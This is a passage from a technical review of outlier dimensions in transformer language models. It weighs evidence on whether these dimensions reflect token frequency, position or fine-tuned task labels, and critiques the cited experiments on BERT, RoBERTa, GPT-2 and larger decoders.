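To test whether token frequency causes outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three copies of BERT-medium from scratch on text with different token frequencies. All three started from the same random weights and trained for 327,500 steps, so only the training text differed.

The first model's training text had a separator token after every sentence. The second's had one separator at the end of each 256-token chunk, which made separators about ten times rarer. For the third, the researchers kept a separator after every sentence but made the other token frequencies more even. If an ordinary token made up more than one in 100,000 tokens of the corpus, they replaced half of its occurrences with random tokens from below that threshold. After training, they fine-tuned each model on MNLI and zeroed its outlier dimensions one at a time.

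| Training text | Dimension zeroed | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, dimension zeroed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 378 | 79.6 | 66.9 | 12.7 |
| Separator after every sentence | 281 | 79.6 | 78.8 | 0.8 |
| One separator per 256 tokens | 378 | 79.2 | 47.4 | 31.8 |
| Separator after every sentence, flattened frequencies | 353 | 76.8 | 75.8 | 1.0 |
| Separator after every sentence, flattened frequencies | 362 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 2.4 |

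In the third model, flattening the token frequencies didn't stop outliers from forming, but removing the most damaging one lowered performance by only 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 in the first model and 31.8 in the second. This is the best evidence that token frequencies help cause the dependence on outliers, because it comes from changing the frequencies instead of only observing them.

The second model is harder to explain. If frequent separators caused outliers, making separators ten times rarer should have weakened the effect. The model had one damaging outlier instead of two, but zeroing it did two and a half times as much harm. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with a single outlier relies on it more heavily. That may be right, but they do not report the effect of zeroing both 281 and 378 in the first model, which would be the fairer comparison. As it stands, the result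 is evidence that separators affect how outliers form, but not that more separators produce stronger outliers.

Puccetti and colleagues also warn that the flattened model is about 3 points worse to begin with, so it may depend less on outliers partly because it is weaker. I don't think this gap is the main worry.

The flattening also garbled the text. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so those rarer than one in 100,000 can together make up at most 30 per cent of the corpus. Replacing half of the rest turns at least a third of the training text into random words. The third model's training text was much less grammatical as well as flatter in token frequency, and either change could have weakened the outliers. The experiment also used only one threshold and one training run per condition.

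### Position embeddings as a source

The competing explanation within the information view is that outlier dimensions encode position. Attention alone ignores word order, so BERT and RoBERTa learn a position embedding, one vector for each input position, and add it to the embedding of the token at that position. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) argue in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* that outliers come from these position embeddings.

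Luo and colleagues ran 20,000 sentences through BERT-base and RoBERTa-base and recorded which dimensions held the smallest and largest values in each hidden state. In RoBERTa, the largest value was always in dimension 588, and the smallest was in dimension 77 for 88 per cent of hidden states. Puccetti and colleagues link the same two dimensions to token frequency. In BERT, the smallest value was in dimension 557 for 97 per cent of hidden states, whereas Puccetti and colleagues identify dimensions 308 and 381. Luo and colleagues probably used a different published copy of BERT-base, since outlier positions differ between copies. The frequency and position explanations are therefore competing accounts of the same dimensions in RoBERTa, but they can only be compared indirectly in BERT.

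The same dimensions stand out in the position embeddings. In BERT, dimension 557 has an extreme value in the first position's embedding, but not in the other position embeddings or the token embeddings. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 has the largest value in 99.8 per cent of the position embeddings from the fourth position on. Luo and colleagues propose that LayerNorm then spreads the outlier to other tokens. LayerNorm applies the same learned weights to every token, so weights that preserve the first position's unusual value also affect all the others. Dimension 557 has one of the six largest weights in the LayerNorm after attention in each of BERT's first ten layers.

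This account better explains where an outlier might originate than what information it carries. If dimension 588 has the largest value in almost every position embedding, it could help distinguish one position from another only through differences in the size of that value.

Luo and colleagues tested for such information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a token's position from its hidden state. Position was almost perfectly predictable in the lowest three layers and less so higher up. To see which dimensions the probe relied on, they multiplied each dimension's value $v_i$ by its weight $w_i$ in the probe and took the absolute value:

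$$c(i) = |w_i v_i| .$$

The outlier dimensions had the highest contributions, with 588 first in every layer of RoBERTa. But this measure favours outliers by construction, because $v_i$ is very large for them. The probe also had no bias term, so it could not add a constant to each position's score. Such constants are useful because early positions are more common than late ones, which short sentences lack. A dimension with nearly the same large value on every token can stand in for the missing constant, and it would then have a high contribution without encoding position. Luo and colleagues note that the outlier values vary little between hidden states.

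Their retraining experiment gives stronger evidence. They trained two RoBERTa-base models from scratch on Wikipedia for 200,000 steps, one with position embeddings and one without. Only the model with position embeddings developed an outlier, this time in dimension 81, which held the largest value in 83 per cent of hidden states.

This comparison has the same problem as the one with flattened frequencies, but it is much worse here. Without position embeddings, an encoder cannot tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and the model trained without them had a perplexity of 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the model trained with them. Outliers may need position embeddings to form, or they may need a model that has learned more about language than which words occur together.

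Luo and colleagues also zeroed the outlier dimensions in the hidden states only after the model had finished running, then used the remaining dimensions to compare words and sentences. Accuracy at judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences rose from 67.5 to 68.4 per cent for BERT and from 69.0 to 69.9 for RoBERTa. On STS-B, a sentence-similarity test, the correlation with human ratings rose from 58.6 to 63.1 for BERT and from 56.6 to 60.6 for RoBERTa. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states to judge film reviews did about equally well with and without the outliers. The outlier dimensions therefore seem to hold little information about word meaning that the other dimensions lack. This is compatible with the severe damage from zeroing them inside the model, where later layers have to compute with the altered vectors.

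Kovaleva and colleagues report evidence that position embeddings don't cause the outliers. In BERT-base, they zeroed selected weights in the token, segment and position embeddings, along with the parameters of the LayerNorm that follows them. Extreme values still appeared at the outlier dimensions in later layers. They give no figures for this test, but the result is consistent with their finding that disabling the same dimensions in the input embeddings barely affects performance.

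The two results are compatible if they apply to different stages. Luo and colleagues' experiment concerns whether an outlier forms during training, while Kovaleva and colleagues' concerns what sustains it in a trained model. Position embeddings could start an outlier that the LayerNorm parameters later sustain without them. In that case, though, what survives would not be position information from the input at that dimension. Based on their layer-by-layer results, Puccetti and colleagues similarly suggest that both frequency and position may play a role.

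In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) connect the frequency and position accounts. They plotted the values of the highest-variance dimension in layer 11 of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet for 10,000 Wikipedia tokens. In all four models, such dimensions responded especially to full stops, to the first token of the input, or to both. Because full stops are very frequent and the first token is defined by its position, a dimension like this would give some support to either account. However, it only separates one or two special cases from all other tokens and does not order tokens by frequency or position.

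They also found that the dimensions that most influenced the similarity between hidden states were often not the ones that most influenced predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant dimensions hardly changed the predicted probabilities. So a dimension can carry a clear signal that the remaining computation barely uses.

### Position without position embeddings

Most recent decoders do not add position vectors at all. They use rotary position embeddings, which act only inside the attention heads. To decide how much weight one token gives another, a head computes a query vector for the token that reads and a key vector for the token that it might read from, and takes their dot product. The rotary method splits both vectors into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates the pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For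 a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$, one pair contributes

$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{n\theta}\,k) = q\cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k,$$

where $R_{m\theta}$ is a rotation by the angle $m\theta$. The result depends only on the distance $n-m$, and nothing enters the residual stream.

Outliers in such models can't be leftovers of position embeddings, because there are none. But rotary models do have outliers, including the massive activations of the Llama models. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, fed every token in LLaMA-7B's vocabulary to the model as the first token of an input. The vast majority produced very large hidden states in the middle layers, although rotary embeddings offer no simple way to tell that a token comes first. (How the model manages this belongs to the machinery view.)

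The same authors compared how position shapes the rest of the stream in GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. They averaged the hidden states at each position over many book passages, which left mostly the effect of position, and reduced the averages to the six directions of greatest variation. In GPT-2, which has learned position embeddings, the positions trace a helix that appears in every pairing of the six directions. In LLaMA-7B, the early positions form a tail that leads into a dense cloud, and the pattern fades after the first few directions. The cause could be the rotary embeddings, or attention outputs becoming more alike as the number of earlier tokens grows. The GPT-2 result matters more for outlier dimensions because it shows that most of the position information in that model is spread over many directions and could not fit in one or two coordinates.

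Models with rotary position embeddings also develop outliers inside the attention heads. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found them in the queries and keys of several models, mostly in pairs of dimensions that rotate too slowly to complete a full turn. These outliers are tied to position encoding, but they are not dimensions of the residual stream.

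The best evidence that a single residual-stream dimension can encode token position comes from *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, by Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024). They fed 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens to several decoders, averaged the hidden states at each position, and looked for dimensions whose smoothed value steadily rose or fell along the string. They found such dimensions in most layers, whether or not the model had position embeddings.

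The signal comes mainly from the causal mask, the rule that a token in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token attends to one token and the 500th attends to 500, so their attention outputs differ systematically even without position embeddings. Encoders have no such mask, so RoBERTa without position embeddings lost word order altogether, and we can infer little about decoders from that experiment.

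Yu and colleagues demonstrated the mask's effect in Mistral-7B, a rotary decoder, with a task in which the model must look up one entry in a list of 50. In layers 2 to 8, they changed the mask so that the wanted entry's tokens could attend only to one another, as if the entry were at the start of the list. Attention to the entry then increased in layers 15 to 20, which they had not changed, and the model found the entry more often wherever it was in the list. Early layers can affect later ones only through the residual stream, so the stream must carry position information that the later layers use.

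Yu and colleagues then subtracted a fixed value from dimension 213 of an entry's hidden states, which greatly increased the attention that the entry received. This is causal evidence about a single coordinate, which the frequency correlations and the probe cannot provide. But the researchers selected dimensions for their steady trend, not their size, and left out the first 30 tokens of each string because values there are often huge. Their work shows that a coordinate can encode position, but not that the outlier dimensions do.

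### Position in always-active directions

A model may also store position along a direction that mixes many dimensions. Researchers look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Most latents are active on a small share of tokens, but some, called dense latents, are active on more than 10 per cent. Researchers had suspected that dense latents were artefacts of the method.

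Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this suspicion on Google's Gemma 2 2B, another rotary decoder. They removed the directions of the dense latents from one layer's hidden states and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, which learned very few dense latents. When they removed the directions of as many ordinary latents instead, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. So the dense latents reflect something in the model's hidden states. Many also come in pairs that point in opposite directions, which suggests that each pair represents the two ends of one scale.

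Some dense latents track a token's position. The researchers projected the hidden states of 5,000 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, onto the direction of every dense latent. They then computed the rank correlation, which does not require a linear relationship, between each projection and the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. They counted a latent as a position latent if its absolute correlation with any of the three distances exceeded 0.4. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. One paragraph latent did not respond to artificially inserted line breaks, so it seems to track real paragraphs.

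Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argue that a constantly active signal makes sense for position, because position always matters to the next prediction. To predict a full stop, for example, a model has to know roughly how far into the sentence it is. This supports a central assumption of the information view, that a model may devote part of every hidden state to a basic fact about the token.

It does not show that this part is an outlier dimension. A latent's direction is a weighted mixture of all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, and the researchers did not test whether any position latent lines up with a single dimension. If the direction were arbitrary, no coordinate would stand out. The researchers also caution that dense latents may cover the right subspace without matching the individual directions the model uses, because an autoencoder can reconstruct the same hidden states from different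 mixtures.

One group of dense latents is a more likely place to find outlier dimensions. In each layer, a pair of latents closely matches the direction along which the hidden states vary most, and a dimension with very high variance would shift that direction closer to its own axis. These latents did not fit any of the interpretable classes, including the one for position.

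## The information view: task labels after fine-tuning

A model can learn to represent token frequency and position during pre-training. Fine-tuning adds information about the answer to a particular task. Rudman and colleagues argue that in some models a single outlier dimension holds almost enough of this information to do the task on its own.

### Classifying sentences with one number

The researchers tested eight models. Four are encoders: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer) and DistilBERT (a smaller BERT trained to imitate the original). The other four are decoders: GPT-2 and the versions of Pythia with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They fine-tuned each model on five GLUE tasks with two possible answers (SST-2, QNLI, RTE, MRPC and QQP), using four random seeds per task.

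After fine-tuning, they ran 500 training sentences through the model and found the dimension of the last-layer sentence vector with the highest variance. Call this dimension $\rho$ and its average over those sentences $\mu_\rho$. The rule for labelling a new sentence $x$ is

$$\text{label}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_\rho > \mu_\rho + \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } x_\rho \le \mu_\rho + \epsilon. \end{cases}$$

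They tried every $\epsilon$ from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5 and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the training data. If the rule was wrong more often than right, they reversed the inequalities. Then they scored the rule on the validation data.

As an example with invented numbers, take SST-2, where label 1 means a positive film review. Suppose $\mu_\rho$ is 20 and the best $\epsilon$ is 4.5, so the threshold is 24.5. The review "a warm and funny film" produces a vector whose value in dimension $\rho$ is 61.3. The rule labels the review positive because 61.3 is above 24.5, without using the vector's other 767 values.

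GPT-2's average accuracy over the five tasks fell only from 81.90 per cent with the full model to 79.66 per cent with one dimension. ALBERT's fell from 85.38 to 80.13. The drops were much larger for BERT, from 83.58 to 69.43, and RoBERTa, from 88.17 to 71.21.

These losses look smaller than they are, because always guessing the more common answer already scores between 51 and 68 per cent. The table compares the single dimension's accuracy with that baseline.

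| Task | Commoner answer | GPT-2 | ALBERT | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | BERT | RoBERTa | Pythia-70M | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.9 | 91.7 | 84.3 | 86.6 | 92.2 | 77.6 | 63.9 | 72.6 | 54.4 |
| QNLI | 50.5 | 85.9 | 88.2 | 82.9 | 91.4 | 69.7 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 66.1 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 59.7 | 63.1 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 55.6 | 70.3 | 54.0 | 52.4 |
| MRPC | 68.4 | 74.1 | 79.7 | 68.3 | 63.3 | 76.0 | 80.7 | 68.8 | 75.1 |
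| QQP | 63.2 | 86.9 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 80.5 | 68.3 | 81.5 | 70.9 | 71.7 |
| Average, one dimension | 57.1 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 65.8 | 63.9 |
| Average, full model | | 81.9 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 84.7 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 76.2 | 80.5 |

In this comparison, GPT-2's largest outlier still keeps about 91 per cent of the full model's advantage over guessing, and ALBERT's keeps about 81 per cent. BERT's and RoBERTa's keep a little under half, and DistilBERT's keeps less than a third. Five of the 40 single-dimension scores are below the baseline. BERT's 68.3 on QQP is only 5 points better than answering "different questions" every time.

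A high score shows that someone can read the label off the dimension. It doesn't show that the model's own classifier reads it there, although Rudman and colleagues write that the value in one outlier dimension "drives downstream model decisions". BERT gives a reason for doubt. Its highest-variance dimension after fine-tuning on SST-2 is probably 308, which was the highest in the copy that Zhao and colleagues examined. The largest outlier alone scores 77.6 on that task, yet zeroing dimension 308 in every layer cost Kovaleva and colleagues' model only 0.6 points. (Timkey and van Schijndel take the opposite view to Rudman and colleagues, that such dimensions contribute little to a model's decisions.)

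### The best dimension is often not the largest

Rudman and colleagues also applied the rule to every other dimension. For nearly all models and tasks, dimensions with more variance gave higher accuracy. The exceptions were RTE and MRPC, where the relationship was weak or absent in several models.

The largest outlier is often not the best one. On QNLI, BERT's largest outlier loses 22.66 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while its fifth-largest loses only 0.56 per cent. RoBERTa has a similar dimension, which loses 1.01 per cent. With the best dimension for each task, BERT averages 82.21 per cent, within 1.4 points of the full model. So single dimensions in BERT can nearly match the full model on these tasks, and the poor scores in the table come from always choosing the dimension with the highest variance.

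The search for thresholds probably exaggerates the link between variance and accuracy, because it uses steps of 0.5 for every dimension. In a dimension with a standard deviation of 0.2, the next thresholds on either side of the mean are 2.5 standard deviations away, so the mean is almost the only useful threshold. In a dimension that varies more, the thresholds are much closer together relative to the spread, so the search has more useful ones to choose from.

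In seven cases, the best single dimension beat the full model. I would not read much into this. Five of the seven are on RTE, which has only 277 validation examples, and the best of several hundred dimensions will do well on so few examples partly by luck. The other two are Pythia-410M on QNLI and QQP. All of Pythia-410M's published accuracies are multiples of 1/128, up to rounding, which suggests that each was computed from 128 predictions. If so, the single dimension got three more answers right than the full model on QNLI and five more on QQP.

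### Why variance and accuracy go together

There is a simple reason to expect high variance in a dimension that carries the label. Suppose the two answers are equally common and that, in some dimension, their average values are $c-m$ and $c+m$. Let the values for each answer follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Then

$$\text{variance} = s^2 + m^2, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi(m/s),$$

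where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$. Before fine-tuning, let $s = 1$ and $m = 0$. The variance is 1 and the accuracy is 50 per cent. If fine-tuning moves the averages apart until $m = 2$, the variance rises to 5 and the accuracy to 97.7 per cent.

If the other dimensions still have a variance of about 1, this one is now at Rudman and colleagues' outlier threshold of five times the average variance. It reached the threshold because fine-tuning encoded the label in this dimension. On this account, outliers are found to carry labels partly because they are defined by their variance after fine-tuning.

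A dimension's variance can also come from sources other than the task label. Multiplying a dimension by 10 raises its variance a hundredfold but doesn't change the best possible accuracy of predicting the label from it. BERT's largest outlier dimension on QNLI must vary mostly for reasons unrelated to the answer.

### Was the label there before fine-tuning?

Rudman and colleagues don't report applying the threshold rule to the pre-trained models, which would be the obvious check, but they do report how the outliers changed.

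| Model | Outliers before fine-tuning | Outliers after, all tasks and seeds | Largest variance before | Largest variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2 | 62 | 0.10 | 4.87 |
| ALBERT | 3 | 60 | 3.74 | 9.30 |
| DistilBERT | 3 | 25 | 0.04 | 4.68 |
| RoBERTa | 4 | 64 | 0.02 | 13.45 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 8 | 619.18 | 3,511.82 |
| Pythia-70M | 2 | 4 | 13.49 | 61.54 |
| Pythia-160M | 35 | 27 | 32.71 | 9.85 |
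| Pythia-410M | 11 | 129 | 12.15 | 6.48 |

The researchers conclude that outliers from pre-training remain outliers after fine-tuning, whatever the task or seed. GPT-2 fits this conclusion best, since its three largest outliers are the same before and after fine-tuning. GPT-2 and RoBERTa both have dimensions that are outliers for every task and seed, and the four most frequent outliers in BERT are also the four most frequent in DistilBERT. The Pythia models fit less well. In the two smaller ones, no dimension is an outlier in more than 70 per cent of runs, and Pythia-160M has fewer outliers after fine-tuning than before, so at least eight of its original 35 did not remain outliers.

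Fine-tuning increased the number of outliers in BERT from two to 62 and the largest variance almost fiftyfold. Most of the fine-tuned model's outliers therefore emerged during fine-tuning rather than persisting from before it, which fits the explanation that separating the two answers creates the variance.

GPT-2 needs a different explanation, because its outliers were already enormous. One possibility is that a large dimension is simply easy for a classifier to use. The classifier that researchers add for fine-tuning computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and turns it into a probability $p$ for label 1. For a sentence whose true label is $y$, the gradients of the cross-entropy are

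$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (p-y)\,x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = (p-y)\,w_i .$$

A dimension with a large value $x_i$ produces a large gradient for its weight $w_i$. Even if the optimizer changes every weight by the same amount, the changes to weights with large $x_i$ affect the score most. Once $w_i$ has grown, the gradient for $x_i$ pushes the layers below to separate the two answers along dimension $i$. This would concentrate the label in a dimension that held no information about the task before fine-tuning. Nobody has tested this directly on GPT-2's outliers.

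Comparing two studies gives a partial answer for BERT and RoBERTa. In *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023) trained these models on GLUE with all the transformer layers frozen, changing only the input embeddings and the final classifier. The results show roughly how much information about each label a classifier can get from the pre-trained layers, and if anything overstate the amount, because the embeddings were also trained.

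On SST-2, frozen BERT scored 88.8 per cent, against 92.0 with full fine-tuning, so most of the information about sentiment was already there. On MRPC, frozen BERT scored 69.7, barely above the 68.4 from guessing, but the largest outlier dimension of a fine-tuned BERT scored 76.0 by itself. The difference is clearer in RoBERTa. The frozen model scored 68.4 on MRPC, the same as guessing, and 53.9 on RTE, while its largest outlier after fine-tuning scored 80.7 and 70.3. In these cases, one dimension of the fine-tuned model predicts the label better than all 768 dimensions of the frozen one, so fine-tuning must have added information about the label to that dimension, or at least put it in a form that a threshold can extract.

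Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, found a similar change on the sentence-similarity task STS-B. After centring the vectors, they removed the 12 directions along which the vectors varied most. This raised the correlation with human ratings from 59.7 to 69.2 in pre-trained BERT, but lowered it from 84.9 to 82.1 in fine-tuned BERT. The dominant directions therefore obscured sentence similarity before fine-tuning but helped capture it afterwards. Their plots also show that words no longer group by frequency after fine-tuning, which suggests that information about the task partly replaces information about word frequency.

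Removing those 12 directions lowers performance by less than 3 points, though, so the remaining 756 still hold most of what the task needs. Similarly, BERT recovers almost completely when researchers zero its outlier dimensions before fine-tuning, so the model can encode the label in other dimensions.

### Linguistic properties in pre-trained BERT

Dimension 308 already encoded information before fine-tuning. In *How Do BERT Embeddings Organize Linguistic Knowledge?*, Puccetti, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta (2021) tried to use pre-trained BERT-base to predict 68 properties of a sentence, including its length, the variety of its vocabulary, the depth of its syntactic tree and the order of subject and object. They used almost 24,000 sentences with annotated grammar.

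Their method, Lasso regression, predicts a property $y$ as a weighted sum of the dimensions and charges a price for every weight. It minimizes

$$\sum_{n}\Big(y_n - b - \sum_i w_i x_{n,i}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i| .$$

The second term drives many weights to exactly zero, so the dimensions that keep a nonzero weight are the ones most useful for the prediction. The researchers ran 816 regressions, one for each of 68 properties at each of 12 layers. Dimension 308 kept a nonzero weight far more often than the average dimension, which they took as a hint that it matters for almost all the properties.

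The penalty on weights favours outliers, however. If one dimension varies ten times as much as another and carries the same information, it needs a weight only a tenth as large and so incurs a tenth of the penalty. Rescaling all dimensions to the same variance first would remove this advantage, but the researchers don't mention doing so. Many of the 68 properties also depend on sentence length, so a dimension that tracked only length could help predict many of them. The surviving dimensions also changed a good deal from one layer to the next, which led the researchers to conclude that BERT does not keep this information in fixed places.

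So dimension 308 probably does carry something about sentences in general before fine-tuning. That is much weaker than holding the answer to a task.

### Would another direction do as well?

Rudman and colleagues did not compare outliers with other directions of equal variance in the same fine-tuned model. Without that comparison, their results can't show that outliers are special. If random directions with the same variance classified sentences equally well, the label information would be spread across the whole vector, and the outlier would just be a convenient place to read it.

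The closest evidence comes from embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for search or classification. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, discarded most of each vector and trained a simple classifier on the rest, using tasks such as judging reviews and detecting toxic comments. With gte-Qwen2, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, eight dimensions worked almost as well as all 3,584. Two dimensions scored 76.34, slightly more than the 75.69 that E5-large, a smaller model, scored with all 1,024 of its dimensions.

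The researchers had kept only the first few dimensions of each vector. When they chose dimensions at random instead, the results were much the same. Eight dimensions chosen at random from 3,584 would usually miss a handful of outliers, so in this model the labels must be readable from many ordinary dimensions. E5-large, by contrast, got steadily worse as it lost dimensions, so the spread of label information varies between models, as it does in Rudman and colleagues' results.

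*When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) takes the compression further and also finds that classification stays close to its original accuracy, while search performance drops the most. Sorting texts into a few classes needs very little information per text, which makes it less surprising that one number is enough in GPT-2.

A useful direction need not line up with any single dimension either. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) separated reasoning tasks from memorization tasks by projecting hidden states onto the line between the two groups' averages. Classification based on this projection was 99.75 per cent accurate, the same accuracy as a classifier that used all 1,024 dimensions. The two groups also differed in vocabulary, so the direction may partly reflect word choice, but the result still shows that one-dimensional classification can work without an outlier dimension.

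### Making the variance more uneven on purpose

If concentrated variance helps a model to classify, then training it to concentrate variance further might improve it. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, tried this. Vectors are isotropic if they vary equally in all directions. The researchers built a measure called IsoScore\*, which is 1 for perfectly isotropic vectors and 0 if all the variance lies along one direction, and added it to the loss during fine-tuning:

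$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}^\star),$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy. A positive $\lambda$ rewards isotropy and a negative $\lambda$ rewards its opposite.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks with five seeds each. Fine-tuning with a negative $\lambda$ beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 comparisons, tied in one and lost in five. The gains are small, averaging about a third of a point and reaching 1.2 points at most. The new method also had the advantage that the researchers could choose the best of 24 settings for $\lambda$ and a second parameter that ordinary fine-tuning lacks. Luck in that choice could account for much of a gain this size, but it would not explain why the best $\lambda$ was negative in all 27 cases.

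Rudman and colleagues cite this result as evidence that larger variance in outlier dimensions is beneficial, but it doesn't fully support that claim. IsoScore\* depends only on how the variance is divided among the principal directions, so it stays the same if we rotate all the vectors. A few dominant directions therefore affect the score in the same way whether or not any of them is a single dimension.

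Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh explain the preference in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) by showing mathematically that isotropy conflicts with both grouping vectors into tight, well-separated clusters and the goals of a linear classifier. The two-answer example above is a simple case, since moving the averages apart adds variance along only one direction. Experiments are broadly consistent with this. In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* (2022), training BERT to classify users' requests made its vectors less isotropic on every dataset. When Rajaee and Pilehvar trained for sentence similarity instead, isotropy rose somewhat but stayed very low.

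### Larger models and generated text

The largest model in the threshold experiment has 410 million parameters, and every task has two possible answers. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment on a model with billions of parameters, or on a task where the model writes free text. Some recent work is indirectly relevant.

Instruction tuning seems to change outliers very little. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B with their instruction-tuned versions and found the outliers in nearly the same places with nearly the same sizes. BERT's increase from two outliers to 62 may therefore be specific to small models trained on one narrow task, though the two studies also define outliers differently.

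Zhao and colleagues' results for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XXL are more direct evidence against the storage of task information in outlier dimensions. The intact model scored 95.9 per cent on SST-2, a test of sentiment classification on film reviews, and it still scored 95.3 with 100 outlier dimensions muted in the encoder and 100 in the decoder. Flan-T5-XL, whose hidden states have half as many dimensions, fell from 94.7 to 67.4 under the same treatment, so this robustness does not extend to every large model.

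*Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) makes the best recent case that outlier dimensions are meaningful. The researchers tested instruction-tuned models, without further fine-tuning, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They zeroed each dimension in turn across all layers and recorded which one reduced accuracy most in each subject. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing each subject's most harmful dimension lowered average accuracy from 56.5 to 42.0 per cent. Some of that drop is due to chance, because the researchers chose the dimensions using the same 50 questions per subject that they scored. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 73.3 to 22.0 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. A drop that large looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of one subject.

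They then ranked Gemma's dimensions by average size and checked which tokens produced the highest values in the top ones. Dimension 2106 responded to biological terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation", and 73 per cent of its 100 strongest tokens in biology questions were biological. Dimension 1046 responded to numbers and mathematical symbols. Dimension 334, which ranked first in both subjects, can hold a massive value on the first token and a signal about the topic on later ones. In one biology question it averaged 2,048 on the first token and reached 130 to 147 on topic words such as "biology" and "Krebs".

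This supports the information view for large models, but the information is about the subject of the text, which is evident from the words themselves. Roh and colleagues did not test whether any of these dimensions indicates which answer is correct.

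## The machinery view: a standing preference for frequent words in the last layer

An outlier dimension could help a model even if its value never changed and so carried no information about the text. Macocco and colleagues argue that something close to this happens in the last layer of most of the large decoders they studied, where outlier dimensions raise the scores of common words such as "the" on almost every input.

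The last layer is a good place to look for what an outlier dimension does, because only the multiplication by the unembedding matrix remains. The researchers write the logits as the last-layer values multiplied directly by that matrix, so the values they use appear to come after the final normalization. Zeroing a dimension there removes its contribution without rescaling the other dimensions, a side effect that complicates ablations in earlier layers.

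### Predictions with and without the outliers

The eight decoders have 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each one read the first 100 words of each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages and predicted the first token of the next word. The researchers repeated the test twice, once with the outlier dimensions set to zero and once with all the remaining dimensions set to zero instead. They recorded each model's accuracy, in per cent, and the number of different tokens it predicted across all the passages.

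| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, intact | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept | Different tokens, intact | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept | As many random dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 | 7,254 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 | 4,518 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 | 2,367 |
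| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 | 5,787 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 | 10,236 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 | 281 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 | 373 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 | 947 |

Zeroing the outliers lowered accuracy in six of the models by between 4.7 and 19.2 points, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed it by more than 0.1 points. In Qwen-14B, zeroing the outliers reduced the median probability of the correct token from about 25 to about 4 per cent.

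The first five models in the table behave alike, and their token counts suggest that the outliers favour common tokens. Without its outliers, Pythia-12B predicts about 50% more different tokens. With only its outliers, it predicts just 195, and it chooses "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. With only 36 random dimensions, it predicts thousands of different tokens, almost all of them wrong. The outliers in the other models favour similarly common tokens. Llama-3-8B's mostly produce "in", the comma, the opening bracket and "and".

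Reaching an accuracy of 4.7 per cent with 36 dimensions requires no knowledge of the passage. "The" and "a" make up 7.5 per cent of the correct answers, so a program that always answered "the" would score between 3.75 and 7.5 per cent.

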